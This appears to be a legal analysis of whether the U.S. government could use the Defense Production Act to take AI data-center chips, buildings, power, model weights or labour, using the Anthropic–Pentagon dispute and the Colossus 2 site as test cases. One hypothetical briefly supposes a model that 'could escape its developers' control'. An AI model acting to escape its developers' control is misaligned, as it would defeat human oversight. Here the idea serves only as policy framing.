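Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. The company refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted every lawful use. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept those terms.

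Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would discourage other military contractors from using its products. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company comply. Amodei replied that the label and the use of the Act contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

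The Pentagon did not fully explain its legal theory, but the natural one was that it could issue a priority order under Title I. Lawyers who examined the threat distinguished between two things the Pentagon might demand through such an order.

The milder demand was for the Claude that Anthropic already sold, without the two restrictions. The government could argue that this was an ordinary product, that the military needed it, and that a supplier cannot use its terms of service to decide how the armed forces fight. Anthropic could answer that the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. It is unsettled whether a limit on use counts as a term of sale, but a limit that Anthropic applies to every customer is more likely to count than one it wrote only for the Pentagon.

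The other possible demand was for a version of Claude retrained not to refuse military tasks. This was much harder to defend, because the same rules let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. Title I gives the government's orders for a product priority over other customers' orders, and it would take a very broad reading to let the government make engineers design a different product. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing it to rewrite how Claude responds would violate its freedom of speech.

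None of this reached a judge. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label but did not invoke the Act. Anthropic challenged the label in court, but that litigation concerned other laws.

This is the only AI episode in which officials wanted something that Title II might have supplied. Anthropic would sell only on terms that the Pentagon rejected, and the last of the three findings in section 201 dealt with an owner who would not offer fair and reasonable terms. If the old text covered model weights, the President could have taken a copy, or the use of one, without Anthropic's agreement on how the government would use it.

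He would still have had trouble with the finding about other sources of supply. On the evening the deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The government could have replied that Claude was better or already in place, but the test under section 201 was whether another source could meet the need, and for many military uses one evidently could. A requisition would also have given the Pentagon the files of a model still trained to refuse some requests, without Anthropic's engineers, so the Pentagon would have had to find other people to retrain and update it.

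### The Act as leverage over Nvidia's board

On November 25, 2026, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act to press the board of Nvidia, the chip designer, to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had resigned earlier that month, and the company announced his return on November 23. The Post cited three anonymous people familiar with the talks, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026). Two of them said that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had taken part.

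A Pentagon official denied the account, telling Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, that the conversations "never happened" and that none of the three men had made such a proposal. Both the account and the denial come from unnamed sources.

Even on the Post's account, the plan was to threaten to use the law, not to use it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the Act does not let the President make personnel changes at a private company. An administration official told the Post that the government could instead "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which might have cut into its profits. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, replied that the law does not support tying up Nvidia in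 government contracts. He thought export controls would have been more effective. Pete Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown, took the idea more seriously, as a sign of how the administration could inject itself into private companies.

There is little reason to think the idea affected the outcome. Raw Story adds that it was unclear whether Trump or Vice President JD Vance ever heard of it, and that, according to a person familiar with the board's thinking, the board did not see the talks as a threat. The administration had other ways to press its case. Cook reported that Trump said he had been in touch with the board himself and had "convinced them".

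Title II would not have helped. Section 201 covered equipment, supplies, materials and facilities, but not company shares, so no requisition could have given the government a vote on Nvidia's board. The President could have threatened to take the company's stock of chips. But to take them he would have had to find that defense needed them immediately, and that finding would have been false if he made it in order to change the company's management. Title I has the same problem, because its purpose is to promote the national defense. Officials could argue that Huang's leadership mattered to defense, but the orders they had in mind would not have been for anything the military had said it needed.

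### An expiry date of December 11

These threats depended on powers that Congress keeps renewing for short periods. The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and Congress later moved the date to September 30, 2026. The latest extension, to December 11, is a single sentence in the stopgap spending law that changes the expiry date in section 717(a) (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 on August 8, and the House passed it by 370 to 48 on September 1 (Edwards, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

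APPA, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, noted that the new date is a week before the 119th Congress is due to adjourn. Congress therefore has little time to do more than change the date again. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on November 23 that the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel thought Congress still had to settle the 2027 spending bills. Another stopgap spending bill is therefore the most obvious place for an extension. In a February analysis, the Congressional Research Service gave the argument that short extensions leave members more time to consider substantive changes. A long extension would take up less of Congress's time over the years.

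The annual defense bill could also extend the Act. French Hill of Arkansas, who chairs the House committee responsible for the Act, proposed an amendment to reauthorize it. The House adopted the amendment by voice vote in a package of unrelated amendments, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, and passed the bill in July. The Senate has its own bill, S. 4784, and the two chambers have to agree on one text. The defense bill had not become law by December 5, so only the stopgap was keeping most of the Act in force.

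It is unclear how much Hill's amendment would change, because members filed very different proposals. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Gary Palmer of Alabama asked only for a new date, September 30, 2031. Another draft filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) repeats provisions from a much longer bill that would rewrite Title I. The official record of the House-passed text, U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists the laws the bill cites, including the section with the expiry date but not section 101, which contains the power to place priority orders. This suggests the House may have adopted an extension without the changes to Title I, though such a list could easily be incomplete.

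If Congress does not extend the act by December 11, the government will lose the power to issue new priority orders under Title I until Congress does. Officials could use section 18 and the other laws that Bush used during the 1991 lapse, and Congress could backdate a later renewal, as it did that year. Those laws would cover military goods much better than energy or medical supplies, because section 18 is limited to the armed forces and the atomic energy program.

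### H.R. 7688 and the new "Title II"

The longer bill is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 25 with members of both parties. The House Financial Services Committee backed it 41 to 0 and reported it on April 15. When the Congressional Research Service described it in August, the Senate had no matching bill. It will die when this Congress ends unless both chambers pass it or put its text in another law.

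The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting Title I to national emergencies and natural disasters declared by the President, and public health emergencies determined by the health secretary. This would be a large change for the Defense Department, which routinely places priority orders, mostly without reference to any emergency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) may do less than that. It puts the emergency condition in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, next to the findings on scarcity that Congress added in 1953. If the condition applies only to that subsection, the government would need an emergency to ration a material across the civilian economy but not to send a rated contract to a shell factory. Congress could easily remove the doubt by putting the condition in its own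 sentence.

Other changes would clearly affect every priority order. The President could no longer use the power when it was merely "appropriate" for national defense, only when it was "necessary". The maximum fine for willfully refusing an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Controls on the civilian distribution of a material would end after a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

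Under the stricter reading, the Pentagon could have sent Anthropic a priority order in February 2026 only if the order addressed a declared emergency. That requirement might not have prevented the order, because presidents keep dozens of declared national emergencies in force at a time, mostly to support sanctions, and one of them might have been relevant enough to support a legal argument. But the bill requires officials to use the powers "to address" the emergency, so a judge could still have asked how a dispute over contract terms related to that emergency.

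H.R. 7688 does not restore requisition. It would give the Defense Production Act four titles, covering priorities and allocations, expansion of productive capacity, general provisions, and the review of foreign investments. The present Title III would become Title II, so the loan guarantee provision in section 301 would move to section 201, which once contained the power to take a factory.

The bill provides for government ownership only by agreement. The government could not buy shares under the Act if that would bring its holding to 15 percent or more of a company. Before any purchase, an official would have to report to Congress that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. The government would then have to try to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible.

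No other bill on the Act in GovInfo's index for the first months of 2026 appears to bring requisition back either. Apart from H.R. 7688, members proposed using the Act for housing, medical supplies and training skilled workers. The House defense bill cites two condemnation laws, one for military land and the other the modern version of the Declaration of Taking Act. Neither covers movable property, so even a broad amendment to them would not let the government requisition AI chips.

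## What the old text would reach at an AI data center

If Congress re-enacted section 201 as it stood after the 1951 amendment, the government could requisition the chips in an AI data center and condemn the building that houses them. It would have a much weaker claim to model weights and no claim to the engineers' labor. The power would suit a military short of computing, but it would be a poor way to stop a dangerous training run.

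### Who owns Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful test case because several companies have a stake in it. *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and company filings, puts the power available to the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts and estimates the capital cost at $35.8 billion. It names SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's startup xAI, as the owner of the chips. SpaceXAI shares the capacity with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes coding software.

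The land belongs to a different legal entity. According to Baxtel's *xAI*, a data-center directory entry, xAI used an affiliate called CTC Properties to buy three parcels totaling 100 acres, including a million-square-foot warehouse, for $80 million. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, quotes a report of the same sale based on property records. He also notes that xAI leases the building that houses the first Colossus cluster, so an official taking that site would have to deal with the landlord too.

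It is less clear who owns the power supply. The gas turbines stand in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and xAI has built power lines and installed Tesla batteries to serve the data center. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that xAI rents turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which at the time owned 600 megawatts of them and had about 400 serving xAI. gentic.news, a weaker source, adds that 900 megawatts of turbines are going into a joint venture owned 50.1 percent by Solaris and 49.9 percent by xAI. But Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes a 1.2-gigawatt plant that xAI built for itself. Both accounts could be right if xAI owns the plant site, which Converge Digest calls "newly acquired", and Solaris owns many of the turbines on it.

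The network divides in a similar way. The switches and cables inside the halls are part of the cluster, while the long-distance fiber outside a data center usually belongs to telecommunications carriers.

AI companies often lease chips or buy them through a separate financing company, so the company named on the building may not own the chips inside. An official would have to determine who does before naming an owner in a requisition order, and the Act's inspection power would help.

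### Which clause covers what

The requisition clause covered equipment and supplies, and the materials or facilities needed to make, service or operate them. The condemnation clause covered "real property, including facilities, temporary use thereof, or other interest therein", as Justice Burton quoted it in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's steel decision. After 1951, requisition was "restricted in the main to personal property", according to Frankfurter's table of seizure laws.

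| Asset at Colossus 2 | Clause that covers it | Words that matter | How sure the reading is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, switches | Requisition; possibly condemnation along with the building | "any equipment" | Almost certain for requisition |
| Land and building | Condemnation | "real property, including facilities" | Almost certain |
| Cooling system | Condemnation for what is built in, requisition for what can be unbolted | "facilities"; "equipment" | Uncertain piece by piece |
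| Gas turbines and batteries | Requisition if movable, condemnation if built in | "equipment" | Fairly sure for rented turbines |
| Gas already on the site | Requisition | "supplies" | Fairly sure |
| Fuel and grid contracts | Neither | No mention of contracts | Fairly sure |
| Capacity rented by Anthropic and Cursor | Requisition of the machines' use, from their owner | "or the use thereof" | Fairly sure |
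| Software that runs the machines | Requisition | "materials" necessary for "operation" | Probable |
| Model weights | Requisition, if they count as materials | "technical information, and processes" | Doubtful, and depends on the purpose |
| Engineers | Neither | "property" | Certain |

### The chips and the building

The chips are the easiest asset for the government to requisition. The 1950 text dropped the wartime exemption for machinery in use, so the government could take chips that SpaceXAI was still using.

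It is less obvious what the government would do with the servers once it had requisitioned them. The filings that Epoch AI cites add up to at least 440,000 Nvidia processors, and the servers need about 830 megawatts. Nvidia commonly sells this hardware in liquid-cooled racks of 72 processors, which would mean around 6,100 racks at the site. The Army could truck them away, but it would then need another building with 830 megawatts of electricity and plumbing for liquid cooling. Few such buildings exist, and they are already full of other companies' chips.

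So the government would want to use the chips where they are, which means it would also need the building. Under the 1951 amendment, it could take the chips by requisition, the faster power, but it would have to go to court for the halls, the built-in cooling and the land unless CTC Properties agreed to let it stay.

A government lawyer might try to stretch the requisition clause to cover the cooling system by arguing that it consists of "facilities" necessary for the chips' operation. Frankfurter's table still lists those words under requisition in 1952, and his phrase "in the main" leaves room for exceptions. The argument is plausible for the air-cooled chillers (Epoch AI counted 121 in September 2025) if a crew can disconnect and remove them, but weak for pipes under a concrete floor.

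The government might also be able to take the chips through the condemnation clause. Burton's quotation from the clause ends in an ellipsis after "other interest therein". The Second War Powers Act of 1942 used nearly the same words about real property, then also covered personal property located on the land or used with it. The 1951 clause may well have done the same. If so, the government could condemn the whole site, including the chips, without making the three findings. It would still have to file a case and deposit the estimated compensation for everything it took.

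It would also need more than one case, because the data halls are in Tennessee and the turbines are in Mississippi, in different federal court districts. The site is also expanding across the state line. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025), xAI bought a building in Southaven, Mississippi, that adjoins Colossus 2.

### Power, fuel and rented capacity

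A rented gas turbine is equipment in the ordinary sense, and the government could requisition it from Solaris as readily as from SpaceXAI. A turbine owned by the joint venture would need a separate order because it has a different owner. The foundations, gas pipes and power lines are more likely to count as real property.

Neither clause lists contracts, so the government could requisition whatever gas was in a tank but could not take over SpaceXAI's agreement for next month's supply. It would have to make its own contract, perhaps with a priority order that put it ahead of the supplier's other customers. The state's permission to run the turbines might not pass to a new operator either. SemiAnalysis reports that Mississippi regulators first let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, an approval they gave to a particular company.

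The public grid could not easily replace the turbines. Baxtel mentions grid connections at Colossus 2, but according to Measured AI, only one of the company's three Memphis-area data centers draws firm power from the grid. A large gas plant stands next door, and Lockwood quotes a description of it as an 802-megawatt Tennessee Valley Authority plant. The government would not need to requisition it, because the Authority is a federal corporation, but the plant already has customers.

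Anthropic and Cursor have a right to computing time at Colossus 2, probably under a contract and not through ownership of particular machines. The government would have no reason to requisition that right. It could requisition the use of the machines from SpaceXAI, and the tenants would lose their capacity. If a tenant had leased specific racks, its lease might be property, and the government would have to deal with both SpaceXAI and the tenant.

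The same problem is more acute in shared buildings. xAI shares a building in Atlanta with other tenants, according to Epoch AI (2026). Under the words "other interest therein", the government could condemn only xAI's part. The other tenants would keep their space, but they would share a roof and perhaps a cooling plant with whoever moved in.

### Software and model weights

The software that runs the machines fits the old text well because the Act counted technical information and processes as materials. The programs that schedule jobs across 440,000 processors are necessary to operate them, as are administrator passwords and the cooling control settings. Some of the software will belong to other companies, such as Nvidia, and the government would need a separate order or a license for it.

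It is harder to say whether section 201 covered model weights. They are certainly information, and most people would call them technical. A lawyer could also describe a trained model as a process, because it is a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. But section 201 covered materials only if they were necessary to make, service or operate equipment or supplies, and a chip works without any particular model.

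The answer therefore depends on what the government wants the weights for. Suppose the Air Force has a drone whose navigation runs on a company's model, and the company refuses to supply the next version. The drone can't operate without weights, so the text covers them about as well as it would have covered an engineering drawing in 1950. Now suppose the Pentagon wants the same model to help its planners write and analyze documents. The only equipment involved is the computer that runs the model, and it would run another model equally well. A government lawyer might then argue that the weights are "supplies", which the old text covered without requiring a link to other equipment, but calling a file "supplies" strains the word.

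There are two broader objections. First, the Act's rules assume a physical object. They let the former owner buy the property back when it is no longer needed for defense, which makes little sense for a company that has kept a copy all along. Second, Congress had dealt with patents separately since 1910, by letting a patent owner sue for compensation when the government used an invention without a license. That suggests Congress did not see requisition as the way to obtain ideas.

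The government would have good replies. The definition expressly lists technical information, and a court should give those words some effect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so "property" in section 201 could cover secret files. A court would probably accept the drone case and reject the document-writing case, though neither result is certain.

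Re-enacting section 201 alone could leave the government with a weaker claim to model weights than it would have under the 1950 Act. If Congress restored the section to the Defense Production Act, the Act's present definitions would apply unless Congress provided otherwise. The present definition of "materials" covers technical information only when it is ancillary to the use of listed things such as components and products, and it no longer mentions processes. The drone's weights might still qualify as ancillary to the use of the drone, but a model the government wanted for its own sake would fit the present definition less well than the 1950 one.

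Taking the servers would not solve this, because Anthropic's files on SpaceXAI's machines belong to Anthropic, much as a customer's goods in a warehouse belong to the customer. If the Pentagon had taken Colossus 2 during its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, it would have gained chips that can run Claude but no right to Claude itself.

### The engineers

Section 201 let the President requisition "such property or the use thereof", but it did not let the President compel anyone to work, because an engineer's labor is not SpaceXAI's property. Even Title I, which let the President reorder private contracts, excluded "contracts of employment". The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would be an obstacle to reading such a power into the text.

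Section 201 would authorize only the taking of property, even under the current definitions, which extend "materials" and "facilities" to some related services. A government lawyer might still cite those definitions to try to requisition services.

Congress has sometimes included rules for staff in laws that authorized seizures. Frankfurter's table includes a 1917 law on food and fuel that let the President regulate "the employment, control, and compensation" of employees at certain seized plants. Section 201 had no such rule. Even the 1917 law gave the government no way to keep employees who left.

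Congress assumed in the 1950 Act that the government would hire the people it needed. Section 710 allowed it to pay experts and consultants up to $50 a day, roughly $700 in today's money, and to employ people of "outstanding experience and ability" without pay. Some AI engineers might volunteer in a war, but many fewer would if they thought the seizure was unjust. Their employer or a rival could also offer them far more to stay away.

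### Taking the use of a cluster

Whether the government takes ownership of the chips or only their use matters more for a cluster than for most property. If it took ownership of the chips alone, SpaceXAI would have empty halls, and the government would need someone else's halls to run the chips. If it took the use of the chips and the halls for six months, everything would stay in place, and SpaceXAI would get the cluster back with six months less useful life.

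The condemnation clause plainly allowed this, and courts already knew the idea. In *United States v. Westinghouse* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between taking a tenant's entire interest and temporarily occupying a building "equipped for the condemnee's business" and full of its goods. A data hall full of servers is such a building. The taking could run for a fixed term with yearly extensions, as in the 1951 Washington case before Morris.

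The government could probably take part of a cluster in this way, because section 201 did not require the President to take all of an owner's equipment when part of it would do. Colossus 2 grew in blocks, and the first has about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts. Requisitioning the use of that block for six months would closely resemble an ordinary cloud contract, except that SpaceXAI could not refuse and the President would set the price.

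It would also resemble an allocation of the facility under Title I, though with a clear duty to pay the owner.

For model weights, there is almost no difference between taking use and taking ownership. Taking the use of a file means getting a copy and permission to run it, while the owner keeps using the original. Taking ownership would add something only if the government also made the company delete its own copies, and section 201 had no provision for that.

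### A wartime shortage of computing

Suppose a war has begun and an attack has disabled several military data centers. The Pentagon needs 200 megawatts of AI computing within two weeks to process satellite and drone images. It asks SpaceXAI for the first block of Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI refuses because it is using that block to train a model.

The finding that defense needs the use of the property is easy to make because the military wants to run its own work on the chips. Congress had this kind of need in mind for machine tools.

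The need is also immediate. According to Epoch AI, land clearing at the site began at the end of February 2025, and the first block appears to have been running by October 19. Even a company in a great hurry took almost eight months, so a new cluster could not meet a need two weeks away. If the Pentagon needed the computing in a year, it could probably build or order its own, and the President could not honestly make the finding.

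The same finding requires that there be no other source of supply, which would be the hard part for the government to prove. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others also run large clusters. If one of them would sell the Pentagon 200 megawatts, the President could not requisition SpaceXAI's. If they all refused, each could argue that the government should have gone to one of the others. A court would most likely read "source of supply" to mean a willing supplier, since otherwise the government could never requisition anything that two companies owned. The text had no rule for choosing among several unwilling owners.

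The government must also have exhausted every other means of getting the use of the property on fair and reasonable terms. SpaceXAI's deals with Anthropic and Cursor show that it rents out capacity and at what price, so an official would have to offer something comparable before requisitioning. If the obstacle was the queue of existing customers, a priority order might solve the problem without a requisition, and a careful official would try one first.

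SpaceXAI might answer that the block is for its own use and that Title I does not make it a supplier of that block. This is the tractor manufacturer's position from the earlier example, and the strongest case for requisition. It could arise only in a shortage so general that every large cluster was full and every owner was unwilling.

### Stopping a training run

Suppose officials learn that a company is four weeks from completing a model they believe could help people make biological weapons, or could escape its developers' control. They want to stop the training run, but they do not want the chips, the building or the model.

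This purpose does not fit the finding about need. The President had to determine that "the use" of the equipment was needed for national defense, but here the aim is to stop the equipment from being used, at least in this way. The government could get around the wording by announcing that it needed the cluster for military work. That would be a pretext unless the need were real, in which case the situation would be the same as the wartime shortage. Section 201 gave courts little room to review the President's findings, but a judge might look harder at a claimed need for 946 megawatts if the government then left the machines idle.

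The other conditions make even less sense. An "other source of supply" is irrelevant, because the government has no shortage and chips available elsewhere would not reduce the danger. Because the government must first seek the use of the property on fair terms, the company could defeat the requisition by offering to rent it the cluster at the market price, starting the week after the run ended.

The current, broader definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so officials could more easily argue that a dangerous model was a defense matter. But they would still have to show that the use of the equipment was needed for national defense.

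The condemnation clause fits somewhat better, because it did not require the three findings. Governments sometimes acquire land to keep people from using it, as when the Air Force holds easements around missile silos that stop the owners from building houses too close. An easement is an interest in land, and the clause covered any "other interest" in real property. The government could therefore try to condemn a right to forbid large training runs at Colossus 2, leaving SpaceXAI free to do everything else there.

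A court might doubt that reading, since the restriction would concern a kind of computation and have little to do with the land. Going to court would also be slow, and a run with four weeks left might well finish before a judge ordered anything.

The larger weakness is that both clauses apply only to particular property. During training, companies regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. If the government took Colossus 2, the company could send the latest checkpoint to another cluster and continue training there without violating section 201. Requisitioning the checkpoint would not help unless the order covered every copy. To stop a run, the government needs a legal prohibition that binds the company wherever it computes and a penalty for disobedience, and section 201 contained neither.

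A cruder method would be to requisition the Mississippi turbines that Colossus 2 depends on heavily, which would shut down much or all of the site without taking any chips. But the government would have to find that defense needed the use of the turbines, when its aim would again be different, in this case to stop the computing.

### Getting control of the machines

Requisition is the faster route in theory. It needs no judge, so an official who had prepared the findings and the valuation could sign the order and send people to the data center the same day. On September 13, 1918, during the First World War, the Army served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling and Stamping Company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day, according to Justice Clark's footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel decision. The Army was acting under a different law, for companies that refused orders,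 so the case is better evidence of how fast a seizure can be carried out than of how section 201 works. Under the steel companies' strict reading of the 1951 text, the government would also have to tender payment for the chips before it took them.

Condemnation would take longer, at least three weeks if the Puerto Rican electricity case is a guide, and would require satisfying two courts. But the government would get the halls and the power connections that make the chips useful.

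On the first day of a requisition, officials could take physical custody of the servers, guard the doors and switch machines off. They could also quickly copy a model's weights if the order lawfully covered them and somebody with access helped. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit data-center link can carry in under half an hour. If the files were encrypted, officials could not read the weights from the seized disks without the key.

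Running the cluster is much harder than shutting it down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a site with 440,000 processors would have about 200 a day. Newer hardware may fail less often, and one failed chip does not stop every job at the site. Still, a new operator would immediately need people who could find faults, replace parts, restart jobs and balance the cooling against the power supply. It would also need a crew for the turbines, and the current crew may work for Solaris.

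The government could ask a court to make SpaceXAI hand over passwords and manuals, which are plausibly part of the "technical information" necessary for operation, but not to make engineers explain how the system behaves in hot weather.

One solution is to bring in another operator. Frankfurter lists several plants that the government took in the First World War and gave to other companies to use. The government requisitioned the Bigelow-Hartford Carpet Company's plant in Lowell, Massachusetts, so that the United States Cartridge Company could make cartridges there. It took the Liberty Ordnance Company's plant in Connecticut after that company failed to deliver guns, and turned it over to the American Can Company. A large cloud company could run Colossus 2 in the same way. It would know Nvidia's hardware but would have to learn the site's unusual power and cooling. It might also hesitate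 to run a competitor's seized cluster if it feared that its own would be seized next.

The other solution is to leave the existing managers in charge, as Secretary Sawyer did with the steel mills. SpaceXAI's staff would keep the machines running, and the government would decide which jobs ran on them. This would work within hours if the company cooperated. If it did not, the government would have to learn the system rack by rack itself, and requisition would save very little time compared with condemnation.

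### The other tenants' work

Section 201 did not protect an owner's customers. If the government took the whole cluster, Anthropic and Cursor would lose their capacity along with SpaceXAI. The Act's liability rule would stop them from recovering damages from SpaceXAI for obeying the order. They would probably have no claim against the government for the lost contracts either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a buyer that lost its steel when the government requisitioned the mill's output.

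How much work tenants lost would depend on how much notice they got. A training run can resume elsewhere from its last checkpoint, but the computing done since then is lost. A service that answers customers' requests can move to another cluster if the tenant has spare capacity there, which it may not have in a general shortage. A tenant with a day's warning could copy its important files and erase the rest, but without warning, its unfinished models and its customers' data would be on machines the government controlled.

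Officials could limit the damage by requisitioning only the block that SpaceXAI used for itself. Section 201 did not require them to do so, and it gave tenants no hearing where they could ask for it. In a condemnation, the judge sets the terms on which the owner gives up possession, so a tenant could at least ask for time to move its work.

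## What owners would be paid and where the money would come from

If the government took a compute cluster, it would owe the owner what the equipment would have sold for on the day of the taking. Private demand for AI computing would count toward that price, but most of the owner's lost profits would not. Congress would have to provide the billions of dollars for the first payment. A permanent Treasury fund would probably cover any amount a court later added.

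The main rules come from Second World War disputes that the Supreme Court decided between 1945 and 1951, so they were new law when Congress wrote and amended Title II.

### What counts toward the price of a chip

Chips are movable goods, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay when it takes such goods, just as it must when it takes land. The Horne family had turned away government trucks sent to collect their raisins, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. Chief Justice John Roberts treated the $480,000 as the compensation a taking would have required.

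Compensation doesn't depend on what the owner originally paid. In 1944, the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company when the legal ceiling price was 6.63 cents a pound. The company had paid 12.7 cents a pound, counting storage and other expenses, and wanted 22 cents, arguing that it could have held the pepper until price controls ended. The Court of Claims awarded 15 cents. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed only the ceiling price, which reduced the award from about $114,000 to about $50,000.

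Justice Black gave two main reasons for refusing to award owners extra compensation for the right to wait until price controls ended. Nobody in 1944 knew when that would happen or what pepper would cost afterwards, and paying more would have rewarded owners who held out over those who had sold to the government willingly.

No ceiling price applies to AI chips today, so a court would look at actual sales. A company that bought processors at $40,000 each would receive $30,000 each if the market price had fallen to that level, or $50,000 if it had risen to that level. Expected price increases would count only to the extent that buyers were already paying more because of them. If Congress capped chip prices during a war, the cap would probably set the compensation for a dealer's stock. SpaceXAI could argue that its installed chips are different, because Justice Black stated that rule for "commodities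 held for sale".

Whether the AI boom counts toward compensation depends on *United States v. Cors*, a 1949 Supreme Court case about a steam tug. Cors had bought the tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875 and spent another $5,699.78 on repairs. Seven months after the sale, the government requisitioned it and offered him $9,000. He took three quarters of that, as the shipping law allowed, and sued. The Court of Claims valued the tug at $15,500 but found that wartime conditions had raised its price by $5,000.

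Some of that increase came from busier private shipping and some from the government's own need for tugs. The Supreme Court held that Cors could be paid for the first part but not the second, because it was unfair to charge the government "the enhanced price which its demand alone has created". The shipping law had a clause on this point and section 201 did not, but Justice Douglas found that the clause and the Fifth Amendment led to the same result on those facts. The rule would therefore very likely apply to a requisition under Title II.

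Suppose a rack of processors sold for $3 million before a crisis and sells for $4 million when the government takes it. If AI companies bidding against each other caused $700,000 of the increase, and military purchases and earlier requisitions caused $300,000, the owner would receive $3.7 million.

Those two figures would be very hard to establish. The Supreme Court overturned the award to Cors partly because the lower court had not separated the two causes. Justice Frankfurter, joined by Jackson and Burton, thought they could not be separated and that the deduction was wrong. He argued that after the government took some tugs, private operators needed the ones that were left, and the price would have risen just as much if a commercial buyer had taken them. An AI company could make the same argument about the fifth cluster in a series of requisitions. Under the majority's rule, though, the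 company would not be paid for whatever the first four takings had added to the price.

Douglas limited the deduction to demand in the particular market, meaning demand for the thing taken, others of its type, and things with the same or related functions. Pentagon purchases of a rival company's AI chips would therefore probably count, but purchases of ordinary memory for missiles probably would not, even if they indirectly made servers more expensive.

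### How quickly chips lose value

The tug was 47 years old when the government took it and still had a market. AI servers lose value much faster, and large cloud companies commonly write them off over about five or six years. If the loss is spread evenly over five years, servers worth $10 billion lose $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day.

That is an accounting convention, not a market price. Resale value could fall much faster when a new generation of chips arrives, because they do more work with the same electricity, or a shortage could hold it up for years. A court would want evidence of what buyers were paying for used servers on the day of the taking, but there may be no comparable sale for a cluster of several hundred thousand processors.

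The fixed valuation date protects an owner whose chips lose value during a long lawsuit. But because chips age quickly, the right to buy property back is less useful to their owner than it was to a factory owner. If the government took $12 billion of servers, it might offer them back three years later for $4 billion, their value by then. The former owner would probably prefer to spend the money on newer ones.

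### Rent for a temporary taking

If the government took chips for six months, it would owe the owner rent rather than the chips' loss in value. The rule comes largely from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945). General Motors had a 20-year lease on a Chicago warehouse full of car parts. In June 1942 the government took about 93,000 square feet of it for a year, and a jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly the rent for bare floor space. But General Motors offered to prove that moving the parts had cost it more than $46,000 and that it had lost more than $31,000 in fixtures. It also still owed its landlord about $40,000.

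The Court ordered a new trial. The rent owed was what a temporary occupant would have paid a tenant to move out of a working warehouse, so reasonable moving costs counted toward it. The government had to pay separately for ruined fixtures. General Motors could not recover lost profits or damage to its goodwill.

A company that leases racks in someone else's data center could use this decision to claim the cost of moving its files and work. In the 1950 Westinghouse case, the Supreme Court said such costs may count toward compensation when the government takes less than the rest of the tenant's lease. A tenant with two years left on its lease could claim them if the government took the racks for six months, but probably not if it took them for the full two years.

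In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court went further toward compensating owners for a disrupted business. The Army took a family's laundry in Omaha in November 1942, kept most of its 180 employees, and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946. The jury set the rent at $70,000 a year to cover taxes, insurance, normal depreciation and a return on the plant, and added $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The Supreme Court approved both amounts and held, by five votes to four, that the family could also claim compensation for the loss of its customers.

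The Court reasoned that the family could only wait. Its money was tied up in a plant it expected to get back, and if it had opened a second laundry, it would have ended up with two. The government had therefore effectively taken the customer relationships as well as the building, and owed whatever a buyer would have paid for their temporary use. Douglas objected in dissent that the Army had no use for the customers and had never served them. Frankfurter answered for the majority that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, not on what the government has gained.

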